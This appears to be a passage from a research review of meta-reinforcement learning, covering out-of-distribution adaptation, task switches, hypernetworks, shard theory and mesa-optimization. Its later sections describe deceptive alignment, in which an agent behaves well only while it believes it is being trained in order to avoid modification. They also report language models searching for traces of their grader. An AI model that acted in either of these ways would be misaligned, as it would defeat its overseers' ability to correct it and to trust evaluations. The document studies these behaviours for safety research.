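The test episodes in *Alchemy* came from the same distribution as the training episodes. A different problem arises when the agent meets something that could not have occurred in training. Histories that include it have zero probability in training and add nothing to the average return, so two networks that differ only in how they respond to those histories score equally well on the training objective.

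However, an unfamiliar task does not always produce an unfamiliar history. If the agent with the red and blue buttons had trained only on task A, a long run of losses on red would still be possible, and an agent using Bayes' rule would attribute it to bad luck. But if a press gave a reward of +5, which is impossible in either task, Bayes' rule would give no answer. The network would still act, in a way that depends on its architecture and the course of its training.

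Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse this problem for language models that infer a task from examples. One of their cases is a user of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". The model may have met the word often, but never as an instruction to write a reply. Because the training data do not determine how a model should interpret such an instruction, the researchers assume that its effect on the model can be extended smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones. They then prove that, with enough examples,

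|M − p| ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε,

where M is the probability the model gives to an answer, p is the probability under the intended task, N is the number of examples, and α and β are positive constants. The first term shrinks quickly as examples accumulate. The second, ε, measures how far the real model departs from the assumed extension, and more examples need not reduce it.

The theorem applies when the unfamiliar instruction is the same throughout the prompt. Suppose it divides the odds of the intended task by 1,000, while each example multiplies them by four. Five examples then outweigh it, since 4⁵ is 1,024. But if every example also has its own misleading label that divides the odds by five, adding examples makes the model's inference worse.

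The intended task must also have occurred in training. If it didn't, no number of examples can select it, but the model may still be able to complete it as a series of familiar steps. Tong and colleagues show that errors can accumulate across these steps, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. They assume that someone has already divided the task into steps.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any architecture that predicts its training data well must adapt to its context on similar data. They call how architecture affects behaviour on unfamiliar data a crucial open question. The regression networks that solved tasks outside their training range show that a network can do better on such tasks than a Bayesian predictor whose prior excludes them.

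### Bandits with the best arms reversed

Some agents do adapt when a pattern from training reverses. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, using bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test.

Their method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm. The researchers ran an algorithm called UCB on many bandits and recorded its choices and rewards from start to finish. They then trained the transformer to predict each choice from everything that came before it. In one standard version, UCB picks the arm with the highest value of

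average reward so far + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and c sets how much the algorithm explores. The second term favours arms it has rarely tried.

Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits. RL² learned to solve bandits like those in training but failed on the reversed ones, and replacing its recurrent network with a transformer generally gave no advantage. A transformer trained only on expert choices did poorly on both kinds of bandit.

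The difference probably arises because UCB has no preference for odd arms. It tries every arm and then follows the rewards, so the transformer had to copy this behaviour even when the best arm was odd. RL² learned from the rewards themselves, and a preference for odd arms usually raised its return. This preference is reasonable at first, but an agent with an accurate prior should abandon it when the odd arms keep failing. RL² may have failed to learn this because the reverse pattern was too rare to affect its average return much.

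Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, cite the reversed bandits as a case that memorized training tasks could not explain. The result does show that the transformer did more than favour the usual arms. But rewards favoured even arms 5% of the time in training, so the reversed pattern was rare but possible. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can overcome a strong prior than that it can handle tasks with a prior of zero.

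In another of Laskin and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find a key and then a door in a dark 9×9 room where it could see only its own position. It received a reward of 1 for finding each. There were 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000. Algorithm Distillation performed close to the best possible level on mostly new combinations. Only the combinations were unfamiliar, since the tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

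Wang, Chandra and Zhang also investigate why training might produce a general learning method when the network isn't copying one. They study a simplified transformer that predicts the value of a state from information about a new task. With certain weights, each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning, which in their simplest case is

v(s) ← r(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s) v(s′).

Here v(s) is the estimated value of state s, r(s) is its reward, and P(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ comes next. In the room where the agent needs five moves to fetch the key and reach the prize, the first layer gives a value of 1 to the state just before the prize, and the second gives 0.9 to the state before that. The fifth layer gives the start its correct value of 0.66.

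The calculation uses only information about the current task, so it works whether or not the task resembles those in training. The researchers prove that the weights that perform it achieve the lowest possible training loss. Other weights may also achieve this loss, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a method that generalizes. The proof also covers only predicting values for a fixed policy, not choosing actions.

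### Giving the agent values for the current task

Instead of hoping that a network learns such a calculation, designers can perform it for the network. This is the idea behind RL³, which Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) describe in *RL³*. As the agent acts, a separate program records how often each action led to each state and reward in the current task. It uses this record to estimate the value of every action by repeatedly computing

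Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′ | s, a) max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

where R̂ and P̂ are the average rewards and transition frequencies observed so far. The network receives the estimates for its current state, the number of times it has tried each action there, and the usual history. The program clears its record when a new task begins.

These estimates do not depend on which tasks occurred in training. After 12 wins and 8 losses on red, the program's estimate is the plain average, 0.20, whereas an agent that knows only tasks A and B would estimate 0.60. The average can be far off after a few observations, and it leaves out the value of exploring. The network therefore has to learn how much to rely on the estimates as evidence accumulates.

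The improvement was small in five-armed bandits. When the arms' reward probabilities came from an unfamiliar distribution, RL³ scored 434.9 over 500 pulls and RL² scored 430.2, each with a standard error of 2.8. In random tasks with ten states, both familiar and unfamiliar, RL² got worse as the time on each task grew, while RL³ kept improving.

The difference was clearest in grids with obstacles, slippery squares and a hidden goal. RL³ did significantly better than RL² in every unfamiliar variation, including grids with denser obstacles or more dangerous squares. When the researchers removed most of the randomness from movement, both agents improved, but RL³ gained 80% more points from the change. Its estimates become accurate sooner when actions have predictable results.

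RL³ has so far worked only where the program can list the states and the agent can see which one it is in. In the larger grids, the extra calculation roughly doubled the computing time per episode. Grouping neighbouring squares in pairs reduced the extra time to 10% and kept more than 90% of the performance. RL³ could not be applied directly to *Alchemy* because its table treats each state and action separately, and an agent in *Alchemy* has to use a potion's effect on one stone to learn about other potions and stones.

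### When the task changes midway

So far, the task has stayed the same throughout an episode. An agent that assumes it always will can be very slow to notice a change. Suppose the agent with the red and blue buttons presses red 20 times in task A and gets the typical result, 16 wins and 4 losses. Each win beyond the number of losses multiplies the odds of A by four, so the 12 extra wins bring the odds to 4¹², or nearly 17 million to one.

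The task then switches to B without warning. Red now loses four times out of five, so losses outnumber wins by an average of 0.6 per press. The agent needs about 20 presses to bring the odds back to even, as many as it took to build them up. It loses 12 points on average over those presses, while an agent that switched to blue immediately would gain 12.

An agent can recover faster if it allows for the possibility of a change. Let h be the chance that the task switches between presses. After using Bayes' rule to update b, its belief in task A, the agent also calculates

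b ← (1 − h)b + h(1 − b).

If h is 5%, b never rises above 0.93, even after a long run of wins. Two losses in a row then lower it to 0.44 or less, and the agent switches to blue. The agent can also switch by mistake when the task has not changed, because two successive presses on red in task A have a 4% chance of both losing.

Training only on fixed tasks does not reward a network for learning the second rule. VariBAD even builds the assumption of a fixed task into its training objective, which requires a single description of the task to account for the entire episode. Training on episodes in which the task sometimes changes would reward a network for discounting old evidence, but how quickly it should do so depends on how often the task changes.

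Old evidence can also become useful again. Run and Ding define the worth of an item in an agent's memory as the difference it makes to the expected return:

E[Q(with the item) − Q(without it)].

The result is negative if the item now misleads the agent. An old item can still help if an earlier task has returned, and a recent one can do harm if the rewards have just changed. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing agents both in cases where they should discard old evidence and in cases where they should recover it. An agent that remembers only recent events could pass the first test, and one that keeps everything could pass the second.

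Sawyer and colleagues tested the first ability in their text version of *Alchemy*. They secretly changed the chemistry after ten trials and let the models play ten more with the earlier trials still in context. The models wrote summaries after each trial and knew from the prompt how rewards and potion pairs work. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse at first but then recovered fully. GPT-4o had played well and improved before the change but afterwards did no better than the random heuristic, so learning the first set of rules did not guarantee that a model could replace them.

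When the researchers removed both the summaries and the hints, the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 collapsed after the change. The experiment does not show which mattered more. Summaries could help by letting a model replace an outdated rule, whereas the raw history keeps all the evidence for the old one. Each result comes from only ten runs, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Letting the context set the weights

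Another approach builds value gating into the network itself. An ordinary network receives the inferred context as an extra input alongside the current observation. A *hypernetwork* instead uses the context to generate some of the weights that process the observation, so the same observation can be processed differently in different tasks. The hypernetwork's own weights stay fixed, so the agent still adapts in-context.

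A hypernetwork is useful when the same action can have opposite effects. Suppose u is +1 if a button normally moves the agent towards its goal and −1 if it normally moves it away. Let c be the distance the button moves the agent, with a negative sign if the controls are reversed. Pressing the button is then worth c × u. If c and u can each be +1 or −1, no weighted sum of the two gives the right value in all four cases. A hypernetwork can handle all four by generating a weight equal to c and multiplying u by it.

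An ordinary network with a hidden layer can also solve these four cases, for example by computing |u + c| − 1. The two solutions differ when a button moves the agent twice as far as in training. If c is 2 and u is −1, the hypernetwork's formula gives the correct value of −2, while the other gives 0. Both fit the training cases perfectly, so which one the agent learns depends on its architecture and how training proceeds. A hypernetwork could also learn a weight-generating rule that fails beyond the training cases.

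In ForkWorld, an ordinary network without memory handled reversed controls perfectly when the researchers gave it the domain as an input, so reversed controls do not always require a hypernetwork. Generating weights from context may help more when tasks vary in more ways. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) gave agents a description of their environment's dynamics and used it to generate the weights of a small module in the policy network. These agents generalized better to new dynamics than agents with earlier designs, and irrelevant details in the description affected them less.

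Unlike the agents in that experiment, those in *Recurrent Hypernetworks Are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) had to infer the context. The researchers used a recurrent network's memory to generate the policy's weights and trained the whole system on reward, as in RL². It outperformed the more specialized methods they compared it with. However, generating weights does not make inference faster. If the hypernetwork generated weights from a belief that assumed a fixed task, an agent that had spent 20 presses in task A would still need about 20 more to change its weights after a switch to task B.

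## One aim in many situations, or several aims switched by context

A hypernetwork gives an agent different working weights in each task, but the agent could still have the same aim in all of them. Researchers explain good behaviour across many tasks in three main ways. Suppose an agent fetches keys when a door is locked and ignores them otherwise.

On the *single-aim* reading, the agent pursues reward and has inferred that a locked door blocks its way. On the *many-values* reading, the agent has no overall aim, and a locked door makes it value keys because past rewards reinforced that response. On the *learned-optimizer* reading, the network compares possible plans and picks the one that best meets its own objective, such as opening doors. Pursuing that objective earned reward in training, but the objective may not be reward itself.

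The readings overlap because a network could both compare plans and have reward as its objective. They differ on what the agent pursues and how it chooses.

### Reward as the only aim

Under the single-aim reading, the agent has learned to estimate how much reward each option brings in the current task, and it chooses by those estimates. A Bayes-optimal agent fits this description exactly, because its aim stays constant while its beliefs change. Trained networks come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in small problems.

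Some of the best evidence for a single aim comes from the eleven-armed bandit task of Wang and colleagues. Their agent first pulled the arm with the lowest average reward, because that arm revealed which other arm paid 5. The single aim of collecting reward explains both that pull and the four that followed. Explaining them by separate preferences would require one for the informative arm and one for each of the ten arms it could identify. The single aim is a simpler description, but the network might still have stored the separate preferences.

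The weakness of this reading is that training measures the reward an agent earns rather than what it values. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward whether it aimed for doors or for red things. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. MEDAL-ADR is a real agent that observed its rewards but did not act on them, and it kept following a partner even though this lowered its reward.

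### Many values with separate triggers

Shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, is the best-known version of the many-values reading. In a summary and critique from December 2022, LawrenceC defines a shard as a computation that results from past reinforcement, becomes active in certain contexts and influences decisions.

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby that learns to like juice. The taste of sugar produces a reward, which strengthens whatever led the baby to drink. The resulting "juice shard" is most active in situations like those where the baby has had juice before, and it favours plans that lead to juice rather than to reward as such. Several shards can be active at once, each making the plans it favours more likely to be chosen.

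For an agent with memory, the context includes what it remembers. In AdA's *Wrong Pair Disappears* task, remembering that objects B and C had vanished could activate a liking for object A. Shard theory also offers a natural explanation of why AdA kept taking the left path when its goal was on the right. Training may have strengthened a habit that the situation triggered regardless of the goal.

However, almost any policy can be divided into pieces like these. A perfect planner that cares only about reward also fetches keys when doors are locked and ignores them when doors are open, and an observer could call each pattern a shard. Shard theory adds something only if the pieces pursue different things and their strength depends on what earned reward in the past, even when something else would earn more now. LawrenceC points out that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure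 for finding shards in a given agent.

### Values that outlast their task

The theory predicts that an agent's values depend heavily on its training history, and researchers can test this without finding individual shards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in agents that learned one goal and then another. In each 8×8 maze, the agent had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, and every other step gave −0.1.

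The researchers trained 12 agents on a single goal each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on eight second goals, which produced 96 more agents and a total of 108. For testing, they added a new colour and two new shapes. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, each of which served as a test environment. They ran every agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

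To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If an agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, this formula implies that it should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the data. For 89.7% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in their training had required this.

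Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued the first goal's colour and shape, even if the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second made agents value that feature more and limited how much they came to value the second goal's new feature.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the current goal's value until it reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 2, every feature starts at 0, and training divides any shortfall equally between the goal's colour and shape.

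| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent already values the black cross at 1 when the second stage begins, because it values crosses. Training therefore has to add only 1 more, half to black and half to cross. The agent then values a red cross at 2.5 and a black cross at 2, so it would prefer its old goal to its current one.

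The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that used only the most recent goal did worse. A version that left out the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered more than their order.

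This is evidence of a value that isn't gated by context. An agent trained on black crosses in the second stage meets no red crosses there, so its liking for red never reduces its reward, and training doesn't push it to lose that liking or restrict it to certain situations. The researchers later trained 190 more agents, many of them in mazes that also contained a worthless object, but their analysis of persisting values did not include these mazes. The agents in that analysis saw only one goal at a time and never had to learn when an old goal had stopped giving reward. The results therefore don't show that values would persist in the same way after training on conflicting tasks.

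They also don't rule out that the agent has a single aim. In a test maze with two objects, the agent can't know which one gives a reward, so an agent whose only aim was reward would also head for whichever one resembled its past goals. A better test would use an agent that could learn during the test that the old goal no longer gave a reward.

The features that persist may be hard to guess in advance. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. In *What is inner alignment?*, the AI researcher Jan Leike describes an earlier maze agent that relied more on colour. After training with yellow gems, it consistently chose a yellow star over a red gem.

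### An optimizer inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that earn a high return. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below".)

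They argue that varied tasks favour such networks, because a network that can search for a good plan doesn't need a ready-made solution to every task. Their simple model assumes that training divides its effort to maximize

(P − f(x))/N + x.

P is the total optimization that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. N is the number of tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network itself does x bits of search in each task, and training uses f(x) bits to build that ability. Training divides the remaining P − f(x) bits between the N tasks.

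Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two tasks, the best value of x is 1, so the network does one bit of searching and training provides almost 5,000 bits of ready-made solution for each task. With 100 tasks, it is best for the network to do 50 bits of searching and for training to provide 75 bits per task. With 200 tasks, it is best to spend all the training effort on the ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. Real training tasks usually have a lot in common, so a network can often reuse the same solution.

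They also argue that memory makes mesa-optimization more likely because it lets a network store intermediate results. They considered RL² and Wang and colleagues' similar method the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

The forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* started a debate about what these agents' behaviour shows. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the behaviour was exactly what basic theory predicts. An agent that can't see which arm gives the most reward must choose based on past rewards, so any good policy will learn during the episode. Training can't replace this learning, because it adjusts the weights only after the agent has acted. Shah thought the results provided almost no evidence of an internal search, since they concerned only behaviour.

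Another commenter suggested that the agent might be following a simple rule, such as choosing the image with the highest recent reward 90% of the time and choosing at random otherwise. A reply cited research suggesting that these networks instead track the same statistics as a Bayes-optimal agent. But tracking these statistics doesn't require a search, since a simple count is enough in the example with the red and blue buttons.

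According to the post, it is hard to imagine how RL² could find targets in unfamiliar mazes without something like a search. The post also cites evidence from Wang and colleagues that their agent planned with a model of its environment. But exploring a maze is different from comparing plans internally before moving, and the apparent planning may have other explanations.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Good behaviour can't show that an agent is searching in the sense of comparing possible plans internally. Shah argued that if search includes any ability to learn quickly, every generally intelligent agent must do it, and these experiments add nothing new. Evan Hubinger agreed that the results were not new evidence of mesa-optimization.

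RL² shows that training can produce a network that learns, but not that the network searches for plans. Later work hasn't settled the question. Fang and Rajan's transformer reached rewards apparently without planning at each choice. Pinon and colleagues' agent did search through possible futures, but only because the researchers had programmed it to.

### What wide training could leave behind

The three readings imply different risks. If an agent's only aim is reward, varied training could teach it to value keys, shields and other means only where they are useful. But it would still seek reward in every context, even where the reward no longer reflects what its designers want.

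LawrenceC argues that varied training may favour this outcome. As an agent trains on more kinds of task, fewer features of its environment remain perfectly correlated with reward. Agents that pursue imperfectly correlated features then do worse than agents that directly pursue a representation of reward. If a cue has an independent 90% chance of pointing towards the reward in each task, the chance that it does so in 50 tasks in a row is about 0.5%. Pursuing the reward itself can never count as a mistake in training, because reward is the measure of success.

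A cue that fails only rarely may still survive, however, because following it barely lowers the average return.

Supporters of shard theory made a different objection in the discussion of LawrenceC's post. They argued that training strengthens only what the agent has done, so it can't favour a strategy the agent never tries. Suppose a glitch in a video game gives a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions. An agent could train for a very long time without ever producing that sequence, and so never learn to exploit the glitch. One supporter thought there was only a 2% to 5% chance that agents would come to base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they would value reward for its own sake to some extent.

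Some recent evidence comes from language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on many tasks, often with an automatic grader that decides the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines "metagaming", in which a model reasons about what kind of environment it is in and what an evaluation might test for. When several models from the line that includes OpenAI's o3 could run commands on a computer, they often considered searching for traces of the grader, and sometimes did.

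Metagaming was more common in a model from late in reinforcement learning than in one from early on. This matched Schoen and Nitishinskaya's earlier finding that metagaming increased during o3's training. Models that metagamed wrote long chains of reasoning and went back and forth between theories of what would score well. In effect, they were inferring their task, and the hidden part was the grader's criteria.

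The single-aim reading would predict this, but a model that looks for a grader isn't necessarily pursuing reward for its own sake. Finding the tests for a piece of code can also be a sensible way to work out what a vague request means. The comparison between early and late models doesn't show whether the variety of tasks caused the increase, because the later model had more training. GPT-5.5 metagamed less than the late-stage model, so the tendency doesn't necessarily grow with each new release.

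If an agent has many values, the main risk is that a new situation will trigger the wrong one, or several at once. The balance between values could also change over time. LawrenceC describes shard theory's prediction that the more strategic values, or "shards", will gradually take control. For example, a shard for health might steer a person away from sweet shops. The shard for sweets would then be triggered less often and reinforced less. An agent that began with many values could therefore end up with only a few.

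A learned optimizer could pursue the wrong objective with considerable skill. Hubinger and colleagues expect that, after long training on varied tasks, such a network would have to learn the objective that training rewards. They describe three ways this could happen:

- The network's own objective changes to match the one that training rewards.
- The network adopts the aim of pursuing whatever its information indicates that training rewards.
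- The network learns what training rewards but pursues it only as a means to its own, different objective.

Meta-RL agents seem closest to the second case, because they have to learn from experience what each task rewards. But the third case, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, could produce the same behaviour during training. In their example, an agent goes through five episodes, of which only the first two are training. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two episodes, training will change its objective to A.

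If the agent goes to B in the first episode, it will reach B only once, whereas if it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in the other three. Going to A is therefore worthwhile only while the agent believes it is in training. This is a form of value gating, even though the agent's terminal aim of reaching B stays the same.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires an agent to care about what happens after its weights change, to understand what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. An RL² agent in a bandit problem or a small maze has little opportunity to learn any of this. A language model may have much more opportunity, because its training text can describe how developers train AI systems.

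### Tests that could separate the readings

Three changes to an agent's situation could help distinguish the interpretations. In the table, the many-values agent responds to familiar cues, and the learned optimizer has an objective other than reward.

| Test | Single aim | Many values | Learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reward input but leave other evidence about the task | Uses the other evidence to estimate reward, and gives up some reward to restore the input if that would help it earn more | Continues as before where familiar cues are present | Continues to pursue its objective, and finds a new route if necessary |
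| Stop rewarding success at the task and reward something else | Switches to whatever now gives a reward | Continues to respond to the old cues | Continues to pursue its old objective, and finds a new route if necessary |
| Present the cues for two tasks at once | Weighs the options by their expected reward | Chooses according to the strength of each cue, and may hesitate | Makes whatever choice best serves its objective |

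Removing the reward input is informative only if the agent has other evidence about its task, and Wang and colleagues' bandit agents had none. Setting the input to zero would not work, because the agent would treat a zero as a sign that it was failing. The agent would need a separate signal meaning "reward unknown" and would have to encounter that signal in training.

Leike suggests training agents without any reward input. Each arm of a bandit produces an observation o, and the hidden reward is r = f(o), where f is the same in every task. To do well, the agent has to store an approximation of f in its weights. Researchers could then test the agent on unfamiliar observations, for which its approximation may be wrong. If it competently chose arms with a high value under its approximation but a low true reward, it would be pursuing something other than reward. Leike proposes correcting this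 with more training on the new tasks, which requires a reward function that designers trust on those tasks.

The second test separates reward from success at the task. Researchers could ask AdA to hold a black cube but reward it only for standing on a blue floor. MEDAL-ADR's misleading partner provided a similar test. But an agent that wanted only reward might also keep holding the cube if its training had given it no reason to doubt that doing so would eventually bring reward. Training the agent with rewards that didn't match its stated goal would remove that problem, but might also teach it to follow rewards instead of goals.

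AdA's reward predictions offer a way around this difficulty. If AdA went for the cube and predicted a reward for holding it, it might be mistaken about how to earn reward. If it went for the cube while predicting a reward for standing on the blue floor and none for holding the cube, reward would not be its only aim.

For the third test, suppose an agent has learned to collect keys in rooms with green floors and boxes in rooms with grey floors. Researchers could first let it discover that the reward for the correct object is now 1 for a key and 2 for a box, then put it in a room whose floor is half green and half grey, with a key and a box at equal distances. If the agent thinks the two tasks are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5 for the key and 1 for the box, so an agent that aims for reward should choose the box. An agent whose values depend only on floor colour should choose the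 key more often as the researchers make more of the floor green, whatever the rewards.

The researchers would have to change the colours and the rewards separately, because more green on the floor could make even a reward-seeking agent think that the key task was more likely. They could also adapt Brown and Young's scoring method to check whether a single set of scores predicts the agent's choices in every room.

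None of these tests can show by itself that a network searches for plans, because it could have learned the same choices as a set of rules. Researchers would also have to look inside the network for evidence that it calculates the results of plans it doesn't carry out. They could then alter one of those calculations, for example to make a rejected plan look better, and see whether the agent switches to that plan.
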